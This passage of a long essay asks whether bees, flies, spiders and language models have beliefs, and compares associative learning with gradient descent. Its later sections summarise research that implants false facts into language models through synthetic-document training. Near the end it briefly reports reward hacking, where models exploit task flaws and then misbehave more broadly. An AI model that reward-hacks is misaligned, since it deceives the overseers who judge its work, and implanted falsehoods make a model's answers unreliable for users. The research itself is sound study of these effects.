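The dance in the last row involves more than repeating a stored direction. The sun's direction changes by about 15 degrees an hour on average, so a bee that dances twenty minutes after leaving the food has to change her angle by about five degrees. Bees inherit a rough representation of how the sun moves, but have to learn the details for where they live. Starzak and Newen conclude that we can describe the dance in terms of belief, although bees use information less flexibly than rats or scrub jays do. They think states can be more or less belief-like, so they don't look for a point at which belief begins.

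Peter Carruthers, who disputed Davidson's argument about surprise, attributes beliefs to bees more readily. In *On Being Simple Minded* (2004), he argued that an animal has beliefs if its stored information and its goals jointly determine what it does, even if it has little information and few goals. On this view, a bee's memory of a nectar source is a belief because it can guide a flight or a dance, depending on what the bee is trying to do. According to Starzak and Newen, Carruthers allows little variation in the degree to which beliefs are separate from motives, and explains differences in flexibility by differences in working memory.

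*The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It requires some representations structured like language, and ways of forming, storing and updating them that resemble ours. It describes the evidence for abstract representation in bees as tentative. One study it cites found that bumblebees can recognise an object across sight and touch.

A bee's memory of a nectar source has a few more uses than the poisoned rat's aversion in Evans's argument, and evolution probably supplied them all. Starzak and Newen's full account also requires an animal to adjust its states in the light of new evidence, but almost any conditioned animal could meet this condition. In *No Trade-Off between Learning Speed and Associative Flexibility in Bumblebees*, colonies that quickly learned to associate yellow with a reward were also quick to reverse the association. But the Rescorla-Wagner rule also predicts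 that an association will change when the rewards do, so reversal is not enough to show that a bee weighs evidence.

### Honeybees in the wrong place

In *Honey bees navigate according to a map-like spatial memory* (2005), Menzel, Greggers and colleagues used radar to record the complete flight paths of bees they had moved to an unexpected place. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes the method. The researchers trained a bee to fly between its hive and a feeder several hundred metres away. They caught it as it was about to leave the feeder, carried it in a dark box to another part of the area it had explored, and released it with a small transponder attached.

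The bee first flew the direction and distance that would have taken it home from the feeder. It then flew around searching. Finally it flew straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive, although it could see neither when it began this last flight.

The first flight could be a learned routine, or the bee may have thought it was still at the feeder. The last flight is harder to explain as a routine because the researchers had not trained the bee to fly home from where that flight began. Menzel and colleagues concluded that bees have a map-like memory.

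In 2023 Menzel's group tested bees that had learned about a food source only by following a dance. The researchers caught these recruits as they left the hive and released them at distant sites. The recruits first flew in the direction that would have led from the hive to the food, but their later searches tended towards the food's location. Freie Universität Berlin (2023) announced this as evidence that bees can fly from wherever they start to a destination encoded in a dance. If so, recruits learn the location of the food as well as the direction to fly from the hive.

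Cruse and Wehner (2011) offered a different explanation in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*. They built a simulated insect that behaves as if it had a map but has none. It relies partly on path integration, keeping a running total of the distance and direction it has travelled from the nest. When it finds food, it stores the total as a vector, and on later trips it compares its current total with the stored one.

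Suppose food source A is 300 metres east of the nest and source B is 300 metres north. The insect flies to A and finds nothing. If it then subtracts its current total from its stored vector for B, it gets 300 metres west and 300 metres north, so it flies about 424 metres north-west and reaches B by a route it has never taken. Only the path integrator can use the insect's position, and no part of the network represents where A and B lie relative to each other, so the insect can take this route without a map, even though it looks as if it is using one.

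Path integration can't bring a displaced bee home, because its running total doesn't include the journey in the box. The simulated bee searches until it comes across a landmark it knows, then flies in the direction stored with that landmark. This explains a straight flight home fairly well. A flight to the feeder first is harder to explain, because a simulated insect on its way home can't use its memories for outward trips unless it switches back to looking for food.

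Menzel's team later anaesthetised bees to shift their internal clocks, which put the sun in conflict with other information. According to Scientific American, the bees first flew the wrong way, as they would if they misjudged the time and so misread the sun, but then corrected their course. A researcher named Dyer accepted this as good evidence against the idea that bees add up vectors fixed by the sun, but still wasn't convinced they have a map. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, call the existence of such maps in insects "highly contentious". They found that walking bumblebees can store several vectors in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place, which might be the basis for a map.

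A bee might have beliefs without a map. Even in Cruse and Wehner's simulation, the stored vector for B can be wrong, and whether the insect uses it depends on which food it is looking for. A map would let the bee combine what it knows in many more ways, which would make its memories more belief-like on Starzak and Newen's account. But a very flexible map could still be insensitive to evidence if the bee added every location it learned without considering the source.

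In the 1980s James Gould ran an experiment that came closer to testing this. He trained foragers to feed from a boat in the middle of a lake. They danced for it at the hive, but he reported that few bees followed their directions. He suggested that the other bees had compared the dance with what they knew of the landscape and found it implausible. If so, they were weighing testimony against background knowledge, but recruits might instead have set out and turned back because they don't like flying over water. In 2008 Wray and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that bees did not reject dances for the lake.

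Honeybees can therefore reach a remembered place from an unexpected starting point, and bees that know of a place only from a dance seem to do the same. Neither the radar experiments nor the lake experiments show that bees can discount a dance they have reason to distrust. One possible test would be to let a bee follow one marked dancer's directions several times and find no food, then see whether the bee ignores that dancer's first dance for a new place while still following other bees' directions.

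There is also some evidence that bees respond to uncertainty. *Interpreting insect behavior through the lens of executive functions* lists a study in which honeybees avoided difficult choices. This resembles the chimpanzees' choice to give up an uncertain cup for a smaller reward, but a bee might avoid a difficult choice just because similar choices had often turned out badly.

### Bumblebees and the nearest ball

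In *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior*, Loukola, Perry and colleagues (2017) taught bumblebees that they could get sugar solution when a small ball was at the centre of a platform. The researchers then moved the ball away, so a bee had to bring it back to get the reward. Some bees first watched another bee, or a model of one, do this. Others saw the ball moved by a magnet under the platform, and a third group saw no demonstration.

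According to the Los Angeles Times (2017), bees that had watched an expert bee succeeded in 99% of trials and took 47 seconds on average. Bees that had seen the ball move by itself succeeded in about 78% and took 84 seconds. Bees that saw no demonstration did far worse. The moving ball would have drawn a bee's attention in both kinds of demonstration, so attention to the ball doesn't fully explain the advantage of watching another bee.

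More surprisingly, the observer bees tended to use the ball closest to the target, although they had watched demonstrators move a ball a long way. They did this even when the closest ball was black and the one they had watched was yellow. A commentator in Scientific American's *Bees Learn Soccer from Their Buddies* (2017) thought this looked like "goal emulation", in which an animal pursues the result it has seen rather than simply copying the movements.

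The bees may also have needed less insight than this suggests. They already associated sugar with a ball at the centre, and moving the nearest ball takes the least effort. The movement was not entirely new to them, since bumblebees drag nesting material around while walking backwards, as bumblebee researcher Dave Goulson pointed out in Science News' *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal*. *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* notes that some untrained bees had rolled balls without a demonstrator. *Social learning through associative processes* uses a computational model to argue that associative learning can produce many kinds of social learning, given suitable inherited preferences.

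A later experiment suggests that bees can learn something quite narrow about balls. In *Prior associations affect bumblebees’ generalization performance in a tool-selection task*, Chow, Lehtonen and colleagues (2022) trained bees to roll a ball to a goal of the same colour, then tested them with a new colour. Bees trained with blue and yellow did very well with orange-red. Those trained with blue and orange-red did no better than chance with yellow, and those trained with yellow and orange-red failed with blue. A bee that had learned to match colours should have succeeded in all three cases, unless it had trouble telling the colours apart or strongly preferred one of them.

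Loukola and colleagues showed that a bumblebee can reach a known result more efficiently than the demonstrator did, but they did not vary what the demonstration was evidence for. Suppose a bee watches a demonstrator tug at the nearest ball, fail to move it, and then use a ball further away. If the bee takes this as evidence that the nearest ball is stuck, it should go straight to the further one. If it then sees the nearest ball roll freely, it should go back to that one. A bee that only wanted some ball at the centre would try the nearest one in both cases.

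### Fruit flies and second-hand danger

Fruit flies can learn to avoid an odour that has never been paired with shock. In second-order conditioning, an experimenter first pairs odour A with shock and then pairs a new odour, B, with A alone. In 2011 Christopher Tabone and Steven de Belle reported that flies trained this way avoid B. This association is more indirect than the one a pond snail forms after a single pairing of a smell with sugar.

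The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the opposite of this result. If A has a strength of 0.657 when B is added, and no shock follows, the prediction error is −0.657. With a learning rate of 0.3, B's strength falls from zero to about −0.2, so the fly should treat B as a sign of safety. The fly may avoid B instead because A has become unpleasant enough to act as a punishment itself, or because B reminds the fly of A.

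A learner that weighed evidence might also avoid B at first, because B comes with A and A has come with shock. But each trial without a shock is evidence that B signals safety, so after enough trials the learner should stop avoiding B. To see whether a fly does this, an experimenter would have to vary the number of second-stage trials. Even if the fly did stop avoiding B, the Rescorla-Wagner rule could explain why it stopped, though not why it avoided B at first.

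In 2001, Björn Brembs and Martin Heisenberg found more evidence of indirect learning. They tethered flies in a flight simulator, where each fly could steer towards or away from combinations of patterns and colours, and punished them with heat. Like rats, the flies showed sensory preconditioning, in this case between a pattern and a colour. But they did not show blocking, which means that a cue that already predicted heat did not stop them from learning about a second cue.

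In this respect, the flies were less sensitive than Kamin's rats to what a pairing was evidence for. This may not be true of insects in general, since Heyes cites reports of blocking in other species. Together, the two studies show that flies can connect events they experienced at different times, but not that they can use that connection for a new purpose or give it up when something else explains the pairings.

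### Spiders that take the long way round

Spiders aren't insects, but their brains are also very small. *Portia* is a jumping spider that hunts other spiders and often approaches them by a roundabout route. In 2016 Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson tested fifteen species of *Portia* and related spiders. Each spider began on top of a tower, where it could see two boxes, one containing prey. The boxes were too far away to jump to and water surrounded the platform below, so the spider had to climb down and take one of two long walkways.

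Once a spider had left the tower, it could no longer see the prey, and sometimes it had to walk past the wrong walkway to reach the correct one. Spiders of all fifteen species chose the correct walkway more often than the wrong one. A reaction to the sight of prey can't explain this, because the prey was out of sight when they chose. They must have kept some information about the prey or the route.

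Cross and Jackson described this as planning, but a spider on the tower might follow each walkway with its eyes and remember only where the right one began. It would then need to remember one target rather than a plan with several steps. Even so, the target would be useful only because of where the walkway led.

The two researchers had also tested what happens when the prey changes. In 2014 they showed each *Portia* a dead spider mounted as a lure, hid the lure behind a shutter for 90 seconds, and then revealed either the same lure or a different one. Fewer spiders attacked when the second lure was a different kind of prey. The spiders had evidently remembered what they had seen, though surprise alone might have made them hesitate.

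Jumping spiders can thus act on information about things they no longer see. These experiments tested the spiders only while hunting, so they don't show whether a spider would use the same information for another purpose, such as avoiding a walkway that leads to a dangerous rival. Another useful test would be to move the prey to the other box while the spider watches, before the spider climbs down. A spider that remembered only its first choice would still take the old walkway, while one that kept track of the prey should switch. A still better test would show the spider that the prey it had seen was only a reflection.

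### Whether association should win by default

In each of these cases, some researchers offer an associative or otherwise simpler explanation, and many think it should be preferred when both explanations fit the evidence equally well. Cruse and Wehner, for example, write that if a network without a map can do everything bees do, researchers can give up the map hypothesis because it is more complex. Researchers usually justify this preference by citing Morgan's canon, which the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan published in 1894. According to the canon, we should never explain an animal's action by a higher psychological faculty if a lower one could explain it. Morgan ranked instinct lowest, then intelligence based on associative learning, then reason.

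Heyes calls the assumption that associative explanations should be preferred by default "simple-mindedness". She thinks Morgan's argument for the canon fails. As the philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out, Morgan assumed that a species could have a lower faculty without a higher one but not the reverse, which would always make it safer to attribute the lower faculty. But on Morgan's view of evolution, each faculty can grow or shrink separately, so this assumption doesn't follow.

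Later defenders of a general rule favouring associative explanations appealed to evolution, arguing that associative learning is widespread and that reasoning probably needs a large brain, which uses a lot of energy. Heyes replies that these considerations favour different explanations for different animals. They support reasoning in an ape, which has a large brain and is closely related to humans. They support association in a fruit fly, but this is evidence about flies and does not justify a general rule.

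Heyes also doubts that the lower explanation is always simpler, because there are many kinds of simplicity. The simulated insect, for example, has no map, but it needs a path integrator, eight motivation units, a collection of separate memories and a system that makes them compete. Someone could reasonably argue that a single map would be simpler.

She is equally critical of "association-blindness", the failure to consider associative learning at all, because researchers have found conditioning in every major group of vertebrates and several groups of invertebrates. *What can associative learning do for planning?* notes that people credit associative learning with the success of game-playing computers, yet often dismiss it as too crude to explain flexible behaviour in animals.

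How much associative learning can explain depends on what counts as associative. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka describe a powerful form called unlimited associative learning. An animal capable of it can learn about new combinations of stimuli and actions, connect events separated in time, and build new associations on old ones. They attribute it to almost all vertebrates, some arthropods (the group that includes insects and spiders) and some molluscs, such as octopuses.

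Halina argues in *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* that researchers should not have to rule out this kind of learning before they credit an animal with reasoning. Her main example is an experiment in which rooks had to get food out of a tube without letting it fall into a trap. Seven of eight birds learned the task, and all seven then solved a second version. Only one, Guillem, also solved two further versions that had no useful visual cue in common. Amanda Seed and her colleagues tentatively suggested that Guillem might have understood the causes involved.

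Halina shows that unlimited associative learning could also explain Guillem's success. In Ginsburg and Jablonka's model, an animal builds expectations about its surroundings and corrects them when they fail. A rook that has handled many objects will have learned that unsupported things fall and that solid things don't pass through each other. It could apply these regularities to a tube that looks unfamiliar.

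Halina objects to calling unlimited associative learning a null hypothesis. In statistics, a null hypothesis usually states that there is no effect, but unlimited associative learning is a detailed claim about what causes an animal's behaviour. Researchers should judge it by the evidence, like any other causal claim. Ruling it out wouldn't establish humanlike reasoning, because there may be many possibilities in between.

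There is another reason not to treat the associative explanation as the modest option. In the model Halina describes, an animal gives more weight to errors in its predictions when it estimates that the information is reliable. An animal that did this well would be responding to the strength of its evidence. If bees learn this way, calling their learning associative gives no reason to deny that they have beliefs.

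Halina recommends that researchers look at an animal's mistakes and limits as well as its successes. An experiment on bumblebees shows why. In *Bumblebees Learn a Relational Rule but Switch to a Win-Stay/Lose-Switch Heuristic*, MaBouDi, Solvi and Chittka (2020) rewarded some bees for choosing displays with larger shapes and others for choosing displays with smaller ones. The bees improved throughout 30 bouts of training. But a closer analysis of their choices indicated that they began by using the relation between the sizes, and later changed to repeating a choice that had been rewarded and switching after one that hadn't. An experimenter who looked only at their scores would have missed this change. Like Adams's rats, which kept pressing for food they no longer wanted, the bees came to rely on something simpler as their training went on.

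## Machines trained by small corrections

The Rescorla-Wagner rule, which predicts much of what rats and bees do, is a special case of gradient descent, the method engineers use to train language models. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. If learning this way gives no reason to credit a rat with beliefs, it may seem to give no reason to credit a language model with them either, however fluent its output.

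### From the conditioning rule to gradient descent

Consider a very simple machine that predicts an outcome by adding up one weight for each cue:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is 1 if its cue is present and 0 if it is absent. If the outcome is λ, a common measure of how badly the machine did is half the squared error:

E = ½(λ − V)²

Gradient descent changes each weight in the direction that reduces E. The slope of E with respect to the weight wᵢ is −(λ − V)xᵢ, so the weight has to move the other way. If η sets the size of the step, the change is

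Δwᵢ = η(λ − V)xᵢ

For a cue that is present, this is η(λ − V), which is the Rescorla-Wagner rule with the weight as the cue's associative strength and η in place of αβ. For an absent cue, x is 0, so the weight stays the same, as it does under the Rescorla-Wagner rule. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published this formula for training electronic circuits in 1960, twelve years before Rescorla and Wagner published theirs.

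A language model has to choose among many possible outcomes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example of "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. In the first phase of training, engineers feed the model the beginning of a passage and slightly adjust its weights, so that it would give the actual next word a higher probability if it met the same beginning again. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

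The usual measure of error here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual word. The network's last step computes a score for each word and turns the scores into probabilities. The correction changes each word's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability if the word came next, and 0 minus its probability if it didn't. If "Louisiana" came next and the model had given it a probability of 0.6, the increase in its score is proportional to 0.4. This is again the difference between what happened and what the model predicted.

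### Where the likeness ends

In the simple machine, the cues never change. Suppose it trains on a tone and a light together, with an error of 0.5 and a step size of 0.3. Both weights rise by 0.15. Its prediction for the tone alone therefore also rises by 0.15, while its prediction for a buzzer stays where it was. In general, training on one stimulus changes the prediction for another by

η × error × number of cues they share

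A deep network has many layers between its input and its output, and training adjusts the weights in all of them. For a small step, a similar formula holds, but the number of shared cues is replaced by a measure of how much the two predictions depend on the same weights (the dot product of their gradients). Training also changes this overlap. Two sentences with no words in common can come to have a large overlap if the network represents them similarly. Strengthening a link between a fixed cue and a fixed outcome is therefore a roughly correct description of what the Rescorla-Wagner rule does, but a poor description of how a deep network learns.

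The training material is also very different, since a language model's training text is full of testimony, arguments and retractions. Suppose it includes the caretaker's remark that the notice about lead is left over from last year. A training step makes this remark more probable after the words that came before it, without working out which other sentences the remark undermines. But representing what the remark undermines makes it easier to predict what people write next. A model may therefore learn from text how evidence works and use this when it answers questions, although every later training step still changes its weights by the same formula.

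### What one text does to a model

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, examined how a single new text affects a language model. They wrote 1,320 such texts with the help of a language model, each containing one of twelve keywords such as "haggis", "Guatemala" and "vermilion". While a model was training on something else in batches of eight examples, they replaced one example in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches with the same new text. They then repeated the procedure with the next text.

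After training on a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, the model was more likely to use "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin, although nothing in the text supported this. The corrections that made the word more probable in the new text had also made it more probable in other sentences about colour. The effect was much weaker in sentences about unrelated themes, such as countries or jobs.

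Sun and colleagues could use how surprising a keyword was in the new text to predict how far it would spread. If the model had given the word a probability below about one in a thousand before training, it tended to turn up afterwards where it didn't belong. The size of a single correction can't explain this, because the error is 0.999 for a word with a probability of 0.001 and still 0.9 for a word with a probability of 0.1. A surprising word may need more corrections before the model has learned it, and each of them may affect other sentences. Learning and spreading increased together in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma, the other two model families in the study. The researchers say they don't know the mechanism.

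They also separated the two effects. When they discarded the largest 8% of the changes that training made to PaLM 2's weights, the unwanted spread fell by a median of 96%, while the model retained the text about as well. So a model can learn a new text without most of the unwanted spread.

Showing a model a text three times, with twenty batches between showings, was enough to produce the predictable pattern of spreading. Getting a model to treat a new claim as true usually takes far more repetition. Engineers keep the steps small because the model uses the same weights for all its other predictions, and a step large enough to teach a fact at once could ruin many of them. Another reason is that the slope gives the right direction only near the current weights.

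In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had one language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated a false claim as true, and then trained another model on them. Training on 500 documents had little effect. The main experiments used 40,000, but the model's answers typically began to agree with the claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens, whereas the tenant needed only one notice.

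All 40,000 documents came from the same description of an imaginary world, so they were not independent evidence for the claim. Someone who knew this would learn almost nothing from the last thousand. But the variety of the documents mattered. When Slocum and colleagues instead trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the description, it did about as well on direct questions but was much worse at applying the claim elsewhere.

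### Facts that don't reach their consequences

A model's ability to apply a claim elsewhere matters more for belief than its ability to repeat the claim. Researchers have tested this since at least 2021, when Hase, Kozareva and colleagues published *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, with criteria drawn partly from the account of animal belief that Starzak and Newen apply to honeybees. A model that accepts that a viper is a vertebrate should give the same answer when the question is reworded, and should also accept that a viper has a brain. Changing its answer about vipers should not change its answer about whether Chile is a country.

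The models, which were tiny by later standards at about 100 million parameters, did poorly. Their answers were consistent across rewordings less than 70% of the time, and their results on logical consequences were mixed. When Hase and colleagues changed one answer, unrelated answers often changed too.

In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported a more striking failure, which they called the reversal curse. A model trained on a sentence of the form "B's mother is A" could not say who A's son was. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) repeated a version of this by fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on descriptions of invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of *A Journey Through Time*. For some celebrities the name always came before the description. When the model was given one of these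 descriptions and four names to choose from, it almost never picked the right one.

The model would have been right a quarter of the time by guessing. It did worse because it tended to choose names that it had learned to predict from descriptions of other celebrities. Training had made Daphne Barrington's description more probable after her name, but not the reverse. A one-way associative link would behave the same way. People also recall some things in only one direction, and someone who knows a poem by heart may be unable to say which line comes before a given one. But the model only had to recognise the name, not recall it, and a person who believed that Barrington had directed the film would almost certainly recognise her name.

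Results reported in 2024 by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues seem to point the other way. They fine-tuned models only on the distances between known cities and a place with a code name. Some models could then identify the place as Paris and use this to answer other questions, although the training text did not include this fact. A single distance fits a circle of possible places, so it takes about three distances to identify the right one. The simplest way to reduce the errors on all the distances may be to represent the code name as the network already represents Paris, and many small corrections could produce that representation. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models.

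Lampinen and colleagues also found that the reversal curse does not always hold. They invented a world of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, and described it in 2,200 short documents. After fine-tuning on these, the model reversed relations better than chance. If it had read that birds include eagles, it might also have read that eagles have wings, which gave it another way to infer that eagles are birds. In a separate test with 69 syllogisms, fine-tuning gave results somewhat above chance, perhaps because a few valid inferences follow the same pattern as ordinary word associations.

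The model usually did better with the documents in its input, where it could use them without any change to its weights. With the celebrities, it then chose correctly almost every time. The researchers used this ability to improve the training by having a model read the documents and write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set worked about as well as putting the documents in the input, and better in many tests. The added sentences followed from the documents, so a learner that had drawn these conclusions during training would not have needed them.

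### Facts that spread

In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, implanting a false claim in a model also changed its answers about many of the claim's consequences. The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. Some were plausible, such as the claim that a certain golfer had turned down a move to a rival tour. Others contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

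One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, to describe the safety rules of a commercial bakery, and to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens get. Another model classified each answer as fitting the false claim or the truth, and excluded answers that could fit either. The trained models generally used the false claims in all three kinds of task, though less often if the claim was absurd. They also did so in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

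Evans objected to crediting a rat with beliefs because it has so few uses for what it learns. These results partly answer that objection as applied to the model. The training documents about cakes did not teach it to program ovens, but it could use their claim for that task too. The model still has no need to bake a cake, and how far it has desires that a belief could serve is a separate question.

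Models that were only given a false claim in their instructions also applied it widely, so Slocum and colleagues looked for signs that the trained models were just pretending to believe it. They told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text containing the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Models that had the claim only in their instructions often gave it up, while the trained models mostly kept it unless it was absurd. When the researchers had a trained model, Qwen 3, reason for longer before answering, it changed its position in at most about 10% of cases.

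Models trained on absurd claims behaved inconsistently. The model trained on the claim about gravity used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text.

The effect doesn't seem to be limited to small models. Across several model families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models adopted the false claims at least as readily as smaller ones. But all of these models are well behind the leading models of 2026, which may have firmer knowledge that is harder for a false claim to override.

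### Training that disregards warnings

Slocum and colleagues count resistance to challenge as a sign of deep belief. It is good evidence that a model isn't pretending, since a model they had instructed to pretend usually dropped the claim when asked to scrutinise its reasoning. But it may be poor evidence that a model responds to reasons. The news that one has just been trained on something false is an undermining defeater, much like the caretaker's explanation of the notice. Someone who understood it should become less confident, but most of the trained models barely did.

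Other experiments by the same group come closer to testing what the training itself responds to. They kept the claims the same but varied how much reason the documents gave to accept them.

| Change to the training text | Effect on the implanted claim |
|---|---|
| Well-known people and institutions vouch for the claim | Almost none |
| Names and affiliations removed | Almost none |
| Everyday language instead of technical terms | Somewhat weaker on some tests |
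| A warning that the document is synthetic and false | Weaker only if the claim is absurd |
| The same warning, with a list of what is false | Weaker only if the claim is absurd |
| Conversations that begin with an instruction to pretend | The claim does not take hold |

Someone assessing the evidence would have given less weight to anonymous documents and none to those marked as false, but these differences hardly changed the effect of training. When the researchers asked the original model whether the documents with warnings were trustworthy, it easily recognised that they were not, but this did not protect it during training.

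The probability that the model assigned to the false claim before training predicted fairly well how firmly the claim would take hold afterwards. This result doesn't distinguish weighing evidence from only correcting errors. Someone who weighed evidence would be harder to convince of an inverse cube law than of a golfer's change of mind, and a learner that only corrected errors would also have more to correct in the case of the inverse cube law.

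The last row of the table needs a different explanation. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the corrections went to a part of the network that handles role-play. Blocking might be a simpler explanation. If the model already has instructions to answer as though the claim were true, it can predict the false answers from them, which leaves little error to correct. In the same way, Kamin's rats learned little about a light when a noise already predicted the shock.

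An experiment in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) partly supports this. They trained a model on documents that each followed a statement of the relevant false fact. At a low learning rate, the model went along with such facts when the statement was present. Without the statement, it was no more inclined to accept them than before training. At higher rates, it began to accept them without the statement too. A further difficulty is that the warnings with lists of false claims should also have made the documents easier to predict, but models came to accept those claims anyway.

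### Four standards for a belief

The behaviour of these models might come from something inside them that works like a belief, or from a large collection of habits. Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning some way for a model to mark a sentence as true or false and use the mark to produce its output. They give four standards, which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree. It should be accurate where we would expect the model to have the right answer. It should be coherent, so that it doesn't mark both a claim and its denial as true. It should work uniformly across subjects, and the model should use it.

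Accuracy is a standard for the representation as a whole, not for each belief, since someone can falsely believe that cakes bake at 450°F. To look for such a representation, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate program that reads a model's internal activity, to tell true from false statements of general knowledge. It also worked on other collections of simple statements. The probe usually classed the implanted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false, except for the most absurd claims.

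This is some evidence of uniformity, since the probe had learned from other subjects. But it gave a similar result for models that were given the claim only in their instructions, and those models often abandoned it under pressure. The probe may therefore detect what a model is currently going along with. In a stricter test, the researchers trained probes to pick out implanted falsehoods, using implanted truths for comparison. These probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. Even a successful probe may be detecting something other than disbelief. For example, the synthetic documents used more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do.

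Sutradhar and Roger instead translated a model's internal activity into the words it would tend to produce, and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on one false fact showed these signs of falsehood for other false facts but not for that one, so training hadn't stopped it from registering falsehood in general. The comparison isn't perfect. A model that rejects a false fact won't normally write text asserting it, so the researchers had such models process text written by another model.

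The same paper reports that models trained on a single false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river. A change in one belief shouldn't cause this damage. Like the spread of "vermilion", it counts against the accuracy of whatever the models use to represent truth.

Their coherence is also limited. The model that used the inverse cube law in its calculations and then called it false treated the same claim in at least two inconsistent ways. The failure to reverse simple relations shows how much a model's answers can depend on the order in which a sentence states a fact. People are incoherent too, but someone who knows who directed a film can usually name the director when given the film and the film when given the director.

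The oven code is good evidence for use, at least in behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein also require the representation itself to help produce the output. A probe alone can't show this, because it can find information that the rest of the network doesn't use. Researchers could test for it by altering the activity that the probe reads and seeing whether the oven code changes from 450°F to 350°F.

There is also evidence that implanted content sometimes fails to guide behaviour as it should. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) concerns reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in a task. Models that learn to do this sometimes begin to misbehave in other ways. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 documents, containing roughly ten times as much text as in the cake experiment. The documents presented reward hacking as harmless because it helps developers find and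 fix flaws. A model that had accepted this should have had less reason to treat its own hacking as a step towards worse behaviour, but the documents did not protect it from that effect. Slocum's group had studied isolated facts and warned that their results might not extend to values or larger systems of belief.

By these standards, the implanted claims about ordinary facts come fairly close to beliefs, and absurd claims much less so. The implanted claims do worst on coherence, and it is least certain whether the representations that probes find are the ones that produce the model's behavior.

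### A process without reasons and its product

Some critics think that no result of this kind could show that a language model has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan's argument that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does at bottom is predict sequences. They reply that Shanahan is inferring how a system works from what its training rewards. Natural selection rewards reproduction, yet people track the truth, at least on some subjects, because doing so helps them reproduce. Tracking the truth may likewise help a network predict text.

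The critics are right that a gradient step takes no account of who wrote a document or whether the next sentence retracts a claim, and that it doesn't work out even simple consequences of the claim. But it doesn't follow that the resulting network has no beliefs, since someone who comes to believe a claim through mere repetition hasn't reasoned her way to it either. Dretske went further and thought that an animal's inner states get their content from its history of training.

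A stronger objection appeals to Helton's condition that a believer must be able to revise her belief with skills she already has. Further training on accurate documents could presumably remove the claim about cakes, but engineers would be doing that to the model, like surgeons operating on Sheryl's brain. To meet the condition, the model would have to be able to give up the claim for good reasons without a change to its weights. Its steadiness in debate is some evidence that it can't, but the experiment didn't compare strong objections with weak ones. A fairer test would show the model an anonymous complaint about burnt cakes in one conversation and a careful series of baking trials in another, and compare how much its answers changed.

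## Language models that learn from one statement in their input

A model that gave up its claim about cakes after reading a series of baking trials would be using in-context learning, which means using information in its current input without any change to its weights. Training took thousands of documents to implant one false claim, but a single sentence in a conversation can affect every answer after it. As with rats and snails, learning quickly does not show belief. A more useful test is whether the model's answers change again when the sentence turns out to be poor evidence.

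### A conversation about a ferry

Suppose Nora is planning a weekend on an island with an assistant built on a language model. She writes that her cousin says the ferry back to the mainland no longer runs on Sundays. She then asks for an itinerary, an email to the hotel and a packing list. The assistant schedules her return for Saturday, asks the hotel for one night instead of two, and leaves out the second change of clothes. Nora then adds that her cousin was looking at last winter's timetable.

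For each reply, the software around the model gives it the whole conversation so far. When Nora withdraws the claim, her first message is therefore still in the input, along with the information that the claim came from her cousin. Unlike an animal that stored only an associative strength, the model has the information it needs to work out what to expect without the cousin's report. But it could also copy the discredited claim, which is still in the input.

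| What Nora writes | A learner that weighs evidence | A learner that repeats its input |
|---|---|---|
| Her cousin says there is no Sunday ferry | Becomes more confident of this, especially if the cousin works at the harbour | Adopts the claim, whoever made it |
| She asks for an itinerary, an email and a packing list | Applies the claim wherever it matters, even if the request doesn't mention the ferry | Applies it when the request resembles the first message |
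| Her cousin had last winter's timetable | Returns to about its earlier expectation and corrects all three plans | Goes on using the claim, or drops it only when the ferry comes up |
| She is sure there is no Sunday ferry, but gives no reason | Changes very little | Adopts the latest statement |

The news about the timetable is undermining evidence, like the caretaker's remark about the old notice. If the assistant now promised Nora a Sunday sailing, it would be going too far, perhaps because it treats any corrected statement as false. An experimenter should also include a remark that sounds similar but hardly matters, for example that the cousin always gets restaurant names wrong.

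Nora's insistence at the end is weak evidence for her claim, since people who stick to a claim when questioned are probably right a little more often than people who drop it. But if she repeats it ten times, the last nine repetitions add almost no further evidence.

### Copying from earlier text

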